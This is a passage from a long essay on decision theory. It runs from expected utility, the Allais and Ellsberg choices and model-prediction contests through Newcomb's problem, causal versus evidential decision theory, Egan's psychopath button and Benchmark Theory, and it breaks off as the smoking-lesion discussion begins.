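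In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility a different kind of support. They proved that a person whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions will choose as if maximizing expected utility on some scale. The person must be able to rank any two gambles, and the rankings must not go round in circles. No outcome may be so good or bad that no odds could compensate for it. The last condition, independence, is that someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, if the two gambles are otherwise alike. None of these conditions has anything to do with the St Petersburg game. (Decision theorists later proved theorems of this type for CDT.)

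The theorem doesn't specify the shape of the utility curve. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) fits expected utility to experimental data using a family of curves with one adjustable number. One value of that number gives the logarithm, and another gives a straight line, which makes the St Petersburg game worth an infinite amount again. So the general theory that economists kept does not solve the puzzle by itself. The logarithm solved the original version, but so did Cramer's square root, and the game gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

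Averaging utilities lasted because it had uses and supporting arguments independent of the St. Petersburg game. The logarithm rested on Bernoulli's assumption about how wealth affects the value of a gain, which he considered only highly probable and to which he knew exceptions. For example, a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value the additional 2,000 more highly than a poorer man would.

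### The Allais and Ellsberg choices

Two later puzzles count against expected utility, at least as an account of how people choose. The economist Maurice Allais published the first in 1953. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a simple version of it in 1979, and Erev, Ert and colleagues (2017), in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, report the results:

| Choice | Option A | Option B | Share choosing B |
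|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% |
| Second | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% |

Most people want the sure thing in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. No utility curve allows both. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. Preferring A in the first choice means that

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

Preferring B in the second means that 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000). Multiplying both sides by 4 gives

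0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000)

which contradicts the first line. The condition that fails is independence, because the second choice is simply the first with a 75% chance of winning nothing placed in front of it.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 puzzle concerns unknown probabilities. One urn holds 50 red and 50 white balls. A second holds 100 balls, each red or white, in unknown proportions. You win 100 if you draw a red ball. In one experiment that Erev and colleagues cite, 47% of people preferred to draw from the known urn, 19% preferred the unknown urn and 34% had no preference. Someone who prefers the known urn for a bet on red seems to think that red has a probability below 0.5 in the unknown urn. If the same person also prefers the known urn for a bet on white, white must have a probability below 0.5 too, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

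Theorists built new models to fit these choices. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people value gains and losses relative to their current position, dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and replace each probability with a decision weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probabilities 0.8, 0.25 and 0.2 get the weights 0.6, 0.29 and 0.26, and that value equals money. The first gamble is then worth 2,400, less than the certain 3,000. In the second choice, A is worth 870 and B is worth 1,040, so the theory reproduces the Allais pattern. Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, applies the weights to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. This prevents the weights from making a plainly worse gamble look better. Tversky and Kahneman adopted the idea in their revised version, cumulative prospect theory.

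For Ellsberg's puzzle, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that people consider a range of probabilities and judge each bet by the worst of them. If the share of red balls could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, bets on red and on white each count as having a 40% chance of winning, so the known urn is better for either bet.

Each of these models fits its puzzle by adding something a theorist can adjust, either the weights or the range of probabilities. These additions may describe real features of how people choose, or they may fit little beyond the puzzles.

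### Tests on new problems

Erev and colleagues name overfitting as the main danger in this field, and designed their project to reduce it. They collected 14 well-known anomalies, including the Allais, Ellsberg and St Petersburg puzzles. Prospect theory originally addressed four of the 14, and earlier work had struggled to fit those four and the St Petersburg game with one set of parameters. The researchers first reproduced all 14 anomalies using 30 problems in a single format, then ran 60 more drawn at random from the same space of problems. Each participant made 25 choices on every problem, and from the sixth choice onwards saw what both options had paid.

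This feedback nearly eliminated the Allais pattern. Before it, 42% of participants took the gamble in the first Allais choice and 61% in the second. Afterward, 60% and 62% did. Rare prizes also became less appealing. Prospect theory gives small probabilities extra weight, but only 29% of experienced participants preferred a 5% chance of 20 to a certain 1.

The team then published a model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) and invited other researchers to beat it at predicting people's choices in 60 problems that nobody had yet run. In BEAST, people compare the gambles' expected payoffs and are also swayed by four tendencies, such as pessimism and a wish to avoid immediate regret. The competition drew 25 entries, three of them versions of prospect theory, and the top 12 were all variants of BEAST. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky,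 Apel and colleagues, 2019; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) describes a second competition in 2018, with 210 problems for building models and 60 new ones for testing them.

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, list errors for both competitions. A model predicts the share of people who will choose each option, and its error is the average squared miss, here multiplied by 100:

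| Model | 2015 test | 2018 test |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, given only the gambles | 5.52 to 7.39 | – |
| BEAST | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Winning entry | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Neural network trained on BEAST's predictions, then on real choices | 0.53 | 0.48 |

An error of 0.99 means a typical miss of about 10 percentage points, and an error of 5.52 means about 23. The machine-learning methods had so few problems to learn from that they needed to start with a theory.

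Prospect theory was never meant for choices with feedback, which might explain why it did badly. To check, Plonsky and colleagues kept only the choices people made before any feedback, in problems that stated all the probabilities. They fitted cumulative prospect theory to 182 such problems and tested it on 48 others. Its error was 1.98, about twice BEAST's 1.00.

But BEAST, which had won on fresh problems, did poorly when the kind of problem changed. Plonsky and colleagues also tested it on 15 earlier experimental settings, where the gambles have at most two outcomes and often differ greatly in expected payoff. They scored each model by the share of predictable variation it captured, with 0% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect model. BEAST scored 88.9% on the 2018 competition but only 36% on these settings, while the best version of prospect theory scored 93.8% on them. The comparison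 is somewhat unfair to BEAST, because the researchers refitted prospect theory, but not BEAST, to these experiments. A hybrid that feeds BEAST's predictions and its underlying ideas into a machine-learning algorithm scored 94.8%. When the researchers trained the hybrid on 14 of the settings and tested it on the fifteenth, it still averaged 85.3%.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, had people choose between gambles in 9,831 problems. They let neural networks find the best possible curves for each theory, using about 9,000 problems, and tested the results on the remaining thousand or so. These are the shares of problems on which each model got the majority's choice wrong:

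| Model | Wrong about the majority |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 18.6% |
| Prospect theory | 17.7% |
| Mixture that switches between versions of the two | 15.9% |
| Neural network with no theory built in | 15.2% |

So decision weights, which prospect theory needs to fit the Allais choices, improved on expected utility by less than one percentage point. The best-fitting weights also distorted probabilities much less than researchers usually find, which Peterson and colleagues attribute partly to their wider range of problems. These results are roughly what we would expect if the Allais choices show a real tendency that is strong in a few specially chosen gambles and weak in most others. However, counting majorities can hide differences in how closely the models predict the exact shares.

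A larger gain came from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other offers, which neither classic theory allows. The mixture does this with only two utility curves and two sets of weights, and needed less data than the unconstrained network.

Andrews and colleagues tested how well theories of choice under risk carry over to new data, using 44 groups of subjects from 14 papers. The subjects had stated the sure sum they considered as good as a given gamble. When fitted and tested within one group, a random forest (a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees) predicted slightly better than the theories. The error of cumulative prospect theory was on average 1.06 times the forest's, and that of expected utility 1.21 times. But cumulative prospect theory was more reliable than the forest when the researchers fitted a model to one group and used it to predict another.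 They divided each error by the smallest that any of their models could achieve when fitted to the new group itself. For cumulative prospect theory, 90% of these ratios lay between 1.02 and 2.62, compared with 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest. The gap disappeared among groups that had faced the same gambles, so the forest's larger errors came more from new gambles than from new people. Prospect theory may owe much of its fame to a handful of puzzles, but it carries over to new gambles more reliably than the patterns a flexible algorithm finds without a theory.

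### Describing choices and advising on them

All these scores measure how well theories describe what people choose. Because no dataset records what people ought to choose, a prediction contest could not decide between the competing theories of Newcomb's problem. Bernoulli meant his theory partly as advice, since he called anyone who gambles a whole fortune a simpleton, however large the prize.

A defender of expected utility can therefore accept every number above and reply that people make mistakes. The statistician Leonard Savage made the Allais choices when he first saw the problem, but on reflection he decided he had been wrong and changed his answer.

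Another argument for independence doesn't rely on anyone's verdict about Allais's case. Suppose a draw offers a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 75% chance of nothing. Before the draw, someone with the usual Allais preferences would pay a small fee to swap the 3,000 for an 80% chance of 4,000. If they won the draw, they would pay again to swap back. They would end up with the original 3,000, minus two fees, and if they lost the draw they would still have paid one. Critics answer that a rational person could make a plan before the draw and stick to it, and so would never pay the second fee.

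## What happened when decision theories were built and repaired around Newcomb's problem?

Expected utility theory does not specify which probabilities an agent should use when an act is a sign of something it does not affect. This question hardly ever comes up in insurance or coin games, but it does in Newcomb's problem, and philosophers developed causal decision theory (CDT) largely to answer it.

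### How CDT took shape

Nozick published the puzzle in 1969 as a conflict between two standard principles, maximizing expected utility and choosing a dominant option, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. He leaned towards dominance when the choice has no influence on the state of the world, but he did not offer a new formula.

Robert Stalnaker suggested one in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and two other philosophers worked it out in a paper that first appeared in 1978. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that someone facing a major decision should ask, of each act, what would happen if they did it. An agent then weights each outcome O by the probability of a conditional sentence:

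U(A) = P(if I did A, O1 would happen) × u(O1) + P(if I did A, O2 would happen) × u(O2) + …

In Newcomb's problem, "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,001,000" is true exactly when the million is already in the box, so its probability is p. The calculation then gives the same results as Lewis's formula. Lewis published that formula in 1981 and argued that the causal theories of the time were essentially the same. He also gave causal theorists their best-known complaint about one-boxers, that they follow "an irrational policy of managing the news".

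James Joyce's 1999 book supplied a representation theorem, like the one von Neumann and Morgenstern had proved for gambles, for what an agent prefers on the supposition of performing an act. It shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions will act as if maximizing expected utility under that supposition. There are two kinds of supposition, which Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, illustrates with a watch. If I learn that I own a Rolex, I should become more confident that I am rich, since mostly rich people buy them, but if I bring it about that I own one by buying it, I become a little poorer. EDT uses the first kind of supposition and CDT the second. Joyce's theorem gave CDT a foundation that does not depend on Newcomb's problem, but EDT can use the same foundation because the theorem covers both kinds.

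The distinction between causing a result and indicating it also applies well beyond the puzzle. Researchers who draw causal diagrams write P(E | A) for the probability of E given that A happens, and P(E | do(A)) for its probability when someone makes A happen. Some have built a version of CDT from the second expression. The warning that correlation is not causation is much older than Newcomb's problem, but the puzzle led many philosophers to accept that the distinction belongs in the theory of rational choice.

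### The prisoner's dilemma

Some philosophers dismissed Newcomb's problem as too bizarre to matter. Lewis replied in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma, which is a common sort of conflict, is a Newcomb problem. In his version you and another player sit in separate rooms, and each of you may take $1,000 or leave it. Each of you also gets $1,000,000 if the other player leaves the $1,000. These are your winnings:

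| | Other player leaves it | Other player takes it |
|---|---|---|
| You leave it | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take it | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The figures are those of Newcomb's problem, with the other player's choice in place of the forecast. Taking the $1,000 corresponds to confessing in the usual story, where each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing but both do better if both keep quiet. CDT recommends taking the money, because you cannot affect what the other player does. If the other player thinks very much as you do, however, your own choice is good evidence of theirs, and EDT recommends leaving it. The clearest case is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which the other player is an exact duplicate of you. (FDT also recommends cooperating with a duplicate.)

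Lewis's argument shows that the dispute could matter in ordinary life. How often it does depends on the payoffs. Let q be the probability that the other player chooses as you do, t the sum you can take and m the prize you get if the other player holds back. EDT recommends leaving the money when

q > 1/2 + t / (2m)

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.5005, so even a slight resemblance between the players is enough. If the smaller sum is half the larger, the threshold rises to 0.75. Two strangers may well not be that similar, in which case EDT agrees with CDT that each should take the money.

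The argument extends the disagreement to new cases but gives neither side new support. Someone who takes both boxes because of dominance will take the $1,000 for the same reason, and someone who finds that reasoning foolish in one case will probably find it foolish in the other.

### Death in Damascus and the psychopath button

The founders of CDT supplied the first awkward case themselves. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Death in Damascus*, retell an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death, who had expected all along to find him in Aleppo, knocks on his door. Now suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, which relies on excellent predictions made well in advance. He will die if and only if the book names the city he is in. If survival is worth 10, the payoffs are:

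| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Once he leans towards going to Aleppo, he has reason to think that the book names Aleppo, so under CDT he should stay. The same reasoning favours going once he leans towards staying. EDT does not settle the choice either, since both cities are equally bad news. The two options are so alike that a theory's failure to pick one hardly seems a fault.

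Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, a paper published in 2007, described cases where one option does seem better. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would much rather live alongside psychopaths than die. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, assigns these utilities:

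| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

Pressing the button does not make anyone a psychopath, so CDT uses Paul's present probability, p, that he is one:

U(press) = p × (−90) + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 − 100p

This is above 0 whenever p is below 0.1. If Paul starts out confident that he is not a psychopath, pressing seems rational under CDT, even though he can be nearly certain that anyone who presses will die. Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational and reports that almost everyone agrees.

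Egan's second case has the structure of the smoking lesion. Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. She has practised and expects that she would hit him, but she knows that a brain lesion causes both most murder attempts and bad aim at the critical moment. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her probability of hitting him if she were to shoot is 0.7, but only 0.2 given that she does shoot. Shooting then has an expected value of 4 under CDT and −6 under EDT. Egan finds shooting irrational too, though he admits that some people lack a clear intuition about this case.

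CDT ignores what an act would reveal about the world, which leads to its verdicts in both the smoking lesion and Paul's case. This seems wise when the act is smoking and reckless when it is pressing the button. Egan adds a time travel case in which you want to save a document that people think perished in the fire at the library of Alexandria. You can go back and either smuggle it out before the fire or try to prevent the fire. You are well equipped, so you may think that you would succeed if you tried to prevent the fire. But you know that the fire happened, so you also know that any attempt to prevent it will fail. CDT can still recommend trying to prevent the fire. Egan concluded that CDT was false and wished he had a theory to replace it.

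One existing repair was to require a choice to be ratifiable. Richard Jeffrey, the leading evidentialist, called a choice ratifiable if no alternative has a higher expected utility on the assumption that one has made that choice. This gave evidentialists a way to recommend taking both boxes. If you assume that you will take one box, you should expect the million to be there, and taking both would bring $1,000 more, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If you assume that you will take both, switching to one box would only lose you $1,000. But applying the test to Paul's choice gives these values:

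| Assumption | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Paul will press | −90 | 0 |
| Paul will not press | +10 | 0 |

Whichever choice Paul assumes he will make, the other is better, so neither option is ratifiable. A rule that permits only ratifiable choices therefore permits neither. This repair worked on Newcomb's problem but failed on Paul's case, which has the same number of options and states.

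### Benchmark Theory

Wedgwood accepts Egan's verdict about the button and CDT's verdict about the boxes, and he designed a theory to deliver both. His title comes from *The Lord of the Rings*, in which Gandalf tells Frodo that we do not choose the times we live in, only what to do with the time we have. Wedgwood says that an agent likewise cannot choose the state of the world, so all that should matter is how the options compare within each state.

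His Benchmark Theory therefore measures each option against a benchmark b(S), the average utility of the available options in state S. It weights the differences by the same conditional probabilities as EDT:

score(A) = P(S1 | A) × (u(A, S1) − b(S1)) + P(S2 | A) × (u(A, S2) − b(S2)) + …

In Newcomb's problem, if the million is in the box, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000, taking one is worth $1,000,000, and the benchmark is $1,000,500. If the box is empty, the options are worth $1,000 and $0, and the benchmark is $500. In both cases, taking both boxes scores +500 against the benchmark and taking one scores −500, so the scores are the same however good the predictor is.

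For Paul's button, the benchmark is −45 if he is a psychopath and +5 if he is not. If we treat pressing as certain proof that he is one, and not pressing as certain proof that he isn't, the scores are

score(press) = −90 − (−45) = −45

score(don't press) = 0 − 5 = −5

and he should leave the button alone. Both scores are negative because either choice is evidence that the other would have been better. The mistake is much smaller if he doesn't press.

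The theory has some general appeal. It agrees with causal decision theory (CDT) whenever the agent's choice gives no evidence about the state of the world, as in most ordinary decisions. When there are only two options, it never recommends a dominated one.

Wedgwood could have set the benchmark at different points, and he chose one partly by looking at the verdicts each gave. If each option is measured against the worst one available, pressing and not pressing both score 0, so the rule doesn't rank pressing as worse. Measuring against the best option gives pressing −90 and not pressing −10, which is the right order, but in another case this rule scores two options equally when he thinks one is clearly better. Setting the benchmark midway between the best and worst options gives the answer he wants in both cases.

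Wedgwood also describes a new case in which the theory's advice is contentious. You must take one of two boxes, and a reliable predictor has filled them:

| | Forecast: Left | Forecast: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $100 | $1,000 |
| Take Right | $120 | $500 |

Benchmark Theory gives Left a score of −10 and Right a score of −250, so according to the theory you should take Left. You would then almost certainly leave with $100, whereas people who take Right almost certainly leave with $500. Wedgwood finds this acceptable because someone who takes Right will have passed up another $500. He reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagreed.

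### Adding a third option

The average changes when the list of options changes. Wolfgang Schwarz exploits this in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* by giving Paul a third option, X, which is no evidence either way about whether he is a psychopath:

| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |
| X | −210 | −10 |
| *Benchmark* | −100 | 0 |

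Pressing now scores −90 − (−100) = +10, and not pressing scores 0, so the advice is now to press, which will probably kill Paul. Adding option X reverses the advice even though X is worse than both alternatives in either state and its own score is negative.

Wedgwood had anticipated objections of this kind and gives two replies. The first is that the ranking of two options may reasonably depend on what else is available. He uses an example with three boxes, A, B and C, to prove that his approach cannot avoid this. When only two boxes are available, his theory ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. Whichever box it recommends when all three are available, it must therefore reverse one of those rankings. Schwarz accepts that extra options can sometimes matter, but argues that they clearly shouldn't in this case.

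Wedgwood's second reply is to leave some options out before calculating the averages. People can always do something dreadful, such as giving all their money to a politician they despise, and he agrees that such "insane" options should not affect the advice. He would exclude any option that the agent is virtually certain never to choose, and any that another option dominates, which removes X.

However, we can simply suppose that Paul is not certain to avoid X. Excluding dominated options is harder to justify than it looks, because the theory's own scores sometimes favour one. In another of Schwarz's cases, you can press a red button, a green button or neither. Your twin faces the same options elsewhere, and you are confident that the two of you will choose alike. These are your winnings:

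| | Twin: red | Twin: green | Twin: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| *Benchmark* | $40 | $30 | $100 |

Red scores 5 − 40 = −35, green scores 0 − 30 = −30, and pressing neither scores 60 − 100 = −40. The theory therefore recommends green, although pressing neither guarantees $60 and green always pays less. The exclusion rule prevents this by removing green from the options, but Schwarz asks what justifies removing it when the theory's main principle ranks it first. With green removed, red scores −27.5 and pressing neither scores −70, so the theory still passes over the guaranteed $60 and recommends red, which will almost certainly pay $5.

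Rachael Briggs pointed out that a troublesome option need not be dominated at all. Suppose there is some further state of the world, of negligible probability, in which X would be the best option. X then survives the exclusion rule and distorts the averages as before. Schwarz also has a case in which no option is even close to being dominated:

| | Twin: red | Twin: green | Twin: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
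| Red | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Green | $0 | $10 | −$40 |
| Neither | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| *Benchmark* | $5 | $5 | −$10 |

Pressing red or green scores +5, and pressing neither scores +10. Benchmark Theory therefore recommends pressing neither, which almost certainly gets you nothing, when either button would almost certainly pay $10. Neither of the theories it derives from would accept that choice. EDT recommends red or green, and a causal theorist can settle on either because both are ratifiable.

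Briggs raised a more abstract problem by comparing choices with elections. If Paul assumes he will press and finds that not pressing would be better, the option of pressing "votes" for its rival. A version of Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions then applies to decision rules of this sort. Wedgwood rejects one of those conditions, that an option must rank above another if every option votes for it over the other. His approach scores each option only on the assumption that it is chosen, and selects the option with the highest score.

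The exclusion rule raises two more difficulties. First, Wedgwood also excludes weakly dominated options, which are never better than some particular alternative and sometimes worse. Game theorists often allow such choices in an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing alone. Second, Wedgwood must hold that adding an option may change how the others rank if the added option is sane, but not if it is insane. He sees no inconsistency, because he thinks only sane options deserve a rational person's attention. But the theory then needs a principled line between sane and insane options, and Briggs's nearly dominated option falls close to that line.

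Changing a payoff can also reverse the advice. Suppose that, if Paul is not a psychopath, ridding the world of psychopaths is worth 100 to him instead of 10. Pressing still scores −45, but not pressing falls to −50, so the advice is now to press. But anyone who thought he should not press because he would almost certainly die has no reason to change their mind.

Benchmark Theory shows several signs of overfitting. It fits the intended verdicts in Newcomb's problem and Egan's button, Wedgwood set its adjustable part with verdicts in mind, and it gives wrong answers when someone adds an option or raises a payoff. There is some reason to accept Gandalf's principle apart from the cases, and Wedgwood presented the theory as a first attempt that needed more work. But he had no representation theorem for it, so it lacked the independent support that Joyce had provided for CDT and EDT.

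### Keeping CDT and rejecting the verdict

Other philosophers think CDT did not need this repair. Ahmed (2010), though better known as a critic of CDT, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb-type cases do not refute CDT, Egan's don't either. He develops the point in *Push the Button*, where he claims that anyone who shares Egan's intuition must give up the transitivity of preference, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

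Schwarz's *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* sets out the argument with three choices. Button A is Egan's. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it costs a small fee and is no evidence that you are a psychopath.

- Between B and doing nothing, you should press B, since you are confident that you are not a psychopath.
- Between A and B, you should press A, according to CDT, because the psychopaths will die either way and A saves you the fee.
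- So between A and doing nothing, you should press A.

Schwarz defends CDT but rejects this argument for pressing. He says the value of pressing A depends on what else you could do, because the alternatives affect what you believe about yourself. In the choice between A and B, a follower of CDT will expect to press A and so conclude that they are a psychopath. Pressing A then has an expected utility of −90, which is still better than −91 for B. This ranking doesn't show what to choose when doing nothing is also an option.

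Schwarz thinks CDT does not tell Paul to press in Egan's original case. Suppose Paul begins with a 2% probability that he is a psychopath. Pressing then has an expected utility of 8, so he starts to lean towards it. But this is evidence that he will press, and therefore that he is a psychopath. Once that probability passes 10%, not pressing looks better and he leans back. The process settles where the two options are equally attractive, with Paul 90% inclined not to press and 10% inclined to press. Joyce defends a similar process of deliberation, after which either act is acceptable.

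Ahmed objects that it is odd to be 90% confident you will do one thing while being indifferent between that and the alternative. Schwarz compares Paul to a donkey between two equally good bales of hay. The donkey can settle on one bale and expect to eat it while still finding the other just as good. Schwarz also accepts that something outside Paul's conscious reasoning may make the final choice.

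This response changes CDT much less than Wedgwood's does. Beliefs should respond to evidence, including evidence about what one is about to do, regardless of Egan's case. The same process applies to the man in Damascus, whose beliefs settle at even odds. But the response does not imply Egan's verdict that pressing the button is irrational, so its defenders have to explain why that verdict seems so clear. Perhaps people judge the case by imagining that they have already pressed the button. Nobody has yet shown that people do this, or that they don't do it in other cases.

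### Later repairs and new cases

Philosophers have kept looking for a theory that recommends taking both boxes and not pressing the button. J. Dmitri Gallow separates two kinds of good news an act can bring. He thinks an agent should ignore signs that the world is already good, but that signs that the act is in a position to improve the world count in its favour. David James Barnett proposes that ratifiability comes in degrees, so that not pressing can be closer to ratifiable than pressing. Abelard Podgorski treats the options as contestants in a tournament.

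Comparing options two at a time has an advantage over Benchmark Theory's averages, because adding X cannot affect the comparison between pressing and not pressing. But the comparisons can form a cycle. If we score each pair in Schwarz's first case against its midpoint, red beats choosing neither, choosing neither beats green, and green beats red. A rule based only on the winner of each comparison cannot rank the three options, even though green is dominated. Theorists must therefore also use the margins of victory or add a separate ban on dominated options, and either addition gives them something else to adjust.

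Grading ratifiability has a different weakness. The simplest way to do it is to assume that an option will be chosen and measure how far it then falls short of the best alternative. Pressing falls short by 90 and not pressing by 10, so Paul should not press, which is Egan's verdict. The rule also picks red or green in Schwarz's second case, where Benchmark Theory picked neither. But if the value of ridding the world of psychopaths rises from 10 to 100, not pressing falls short by 100, and under the rule Paul should press. More elaborate versions might avoid this.

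Ahmed and Adam Elga have since tested CDT on bets about the laws of nature, which need no predictor. Suppose you are confident in D, a theory of physics on which the past fixes everything that happens. In the first problem, raising your hand is a bet on D and keeping it down is a bet against D. It seems you should raise it. In the second problem, H is a statement about the distant past, and if D and H are both true, you will raise your hand. You win a large prize if H is true, and a small bonus if you keep your hand down. You cannot influence the past, so according to CDT you should keep your hand down.

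Elga proved that no single way of supposing the two acts, applied to the same starting beliefs, can support both answers. To bet on D, you must remain confident of D even on the supposition that you keep your hand down. To collect the bonus, you must think H just as likely on that supposition as on the supposition that you raise it. But D and H cannot both be true if your hand stays down. Fusco replies that your beliefs about what you will do change as you deliberate, so you would not bring the same beliefs to both problems, and Elga's proof does not apply. Schwarz used the same idea for Egan's psychopath button, and its usefulness in a problem about physics is some evidence that it applies beyond that case.

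In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment responds to Ahmed's examples with a new theory, on which an act's value depends on what would follow if everything causally unaffected by the decision stayed as it is. He argues that some new account is needed "to get all cases right". Williamson worries about this ambition because one of the verdicts about the cases might be wrong.

CDT also has difficulties with choices that involve no strange evidence. *Why would you do that?*, a post on Schwarz's blog, considers someone who is afraid of heights and sensibly stays away from a cliff. CDT evaluates walking to the edge by what would happen if they did it. If they would no longer be afraid, the walk looks pleasant, which is the wrong result. If they would still be afraid and would walk there only through some glitch in the brain, they would presumably turn round at once and seek medical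 advice, which is not what we meant to evaluate either. The post leaves this problem unsolved, though it is otherwise critical of the alleged counterexamples to CDT.

### Is Newcomb's problem defective?

All these repairs still recommend taking both boxes, or at least assume that the puzzle has a correct answer. Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that the usual description leaves out too much to determine one. Suppose we know only that the predictor is right 90% of the time. If 90% of people take both boxes, a predictor could achieve this by always predicting that choice. The opaque box would then always be empty, and EDT would join CDT in recommending both boxes. Levi's complaint was fair for many early versions, but philosophers can answer it by specifying that the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, as Neal does.

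In 1983 Jeffrey described Newcomb's problem as a case where the standard theory of belief and choice might fail. By 2004 he had decided that it was not a genuine decision problem, and compared it to Escher's picture of a staircase that keeps climbing yet returns to its starting point.

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, tries to identify exactly what is wrong with Newcomb's problem. The chooser tries to do the opposite of what the predictor forecasts, and the predictor forecasts whatever the chooser does. Together these imply that the chooser does the opposite of what the chooser does. Slezak sees the same circularity in the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and concludes that neither box choice is correct. He thinks realistic versions of the problem mislead us because they replace the predictor's mysterious success with an ordinary cause.

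But nothing in the puzzle requires the chooser to try to outwit the predictor. Someone who takes one box and finds a million in it has done what the predictor forecast, which involves no contradiction. A predictor who is right 60% of the time creates no paradox either, and EDT and CDT still recommend different choices. Slezak himself describes how the puzzle could be set up in a laboratory. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, so a computer could fill the box in time. If this would work, the situation is possible, unlike Escher's staircase.

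Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, accept that Newcomb's problem is coherent but deny that it can test decision theories. One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, and two-boxers ask one-boxers why they aren't richer, since they left $1,000 behind. Neither question gives the other side a reason it recognizes. Bourne and Caddick Bourne argue that each choice can make a person look absurd, but that looking absurd is different from being irrational. Their diagnosis fits a debate that has lasted more than fifty years. If they are right, theorists need evidence from outside Newcomb's problem to tell whether CDT is better than EDT.

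### A computer that sometimes freezes

Vassend (2022) offers such evidence in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*. In the example, your computer usually works but sometimes freezes. There is no repair shop nearby and you know nothing about computers, so you can either tinker with it or leave it alone. You reason that leaving it alone will not change how well it works and that tinkering will probably make it worse, so you leave it alone. This reasoning seems excellent, and it needs no exact probabilities.

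Vassend argues that EDT cannot represent it. For an evidentialist, an act makes no difference to a result if the result is just as likely given the act as it was before. Suppose that the computer will work with probability 0.9 given that you leave it alone and 0.5 given that you tinker, and that you are equally likely to do either. Your overall probability that it will work is then

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

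and leaving it alone raises this to 0.9. The overall probability is always an average of the other two, so if tinkering lowers it, leaving the computer alone has to raise it. The two halves of your reasoning cannot both be true. CDT has no such trouble, because it can treat tinkering as an intervention and leaving the computer alone as the absence of one.

EDT still gives the right advice, since 0.9 is more than 0.5. An evidentialist can say that a decision theory only has to identify the best act, not reproduce every good argument for it. Vassend replies that a complete theory should also explain why the act is best. He adds that if evidentialists may freely use causal reasoning to arrive at their probabilities, EDT and CDT barely differ. His example, which is very unlike a predictor case, supports the causal idea behind CDT. It does not support taking both boxes, because the act that is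 the best news in his example also has the best results.

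## Is the smoking lesion a fair test of a decision theory?

EDT gives the right answer in Vassend's frozen computer case, but its critics have long wanted a case where its answer is plainly wrong. People disagreed too much about Newcomb's problem for it to be that case, so many critics turned to the smoking lesion, where almost everyone thinks you should smoke and EDT seems to imply that you shouldn't.

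Philosophers call cases like this medical Newcomb problems. Dohrn's *Egan and Agents* discusses one by Huw Price in which doctors discover that an early stage of migraine makes people eat chocolate, and that the headache comes whether they eat any or not. Coco loves chocolate and gets migraines, and the discovery seems to leave him no reason to give it up. Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* describes lay intuitions as "notoriously split" on Newcomb's problem but "unequivocally in favor of CDT" on the medical cases. A few people disagree. The blog post *Did EDT get it right all along?* argues that abstaining, the medical equivalent of one-boxing, is correct.

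People who abstain from smoking tend to be healthier, just as one-boxers tend to end up richer, but hardly anyone thinks the abstainers' better health is a good reason to abstain. Most healthy abstainers never had the lesion, and giving up cigarettes does not change whether a smoker has it.

### The tickle defence

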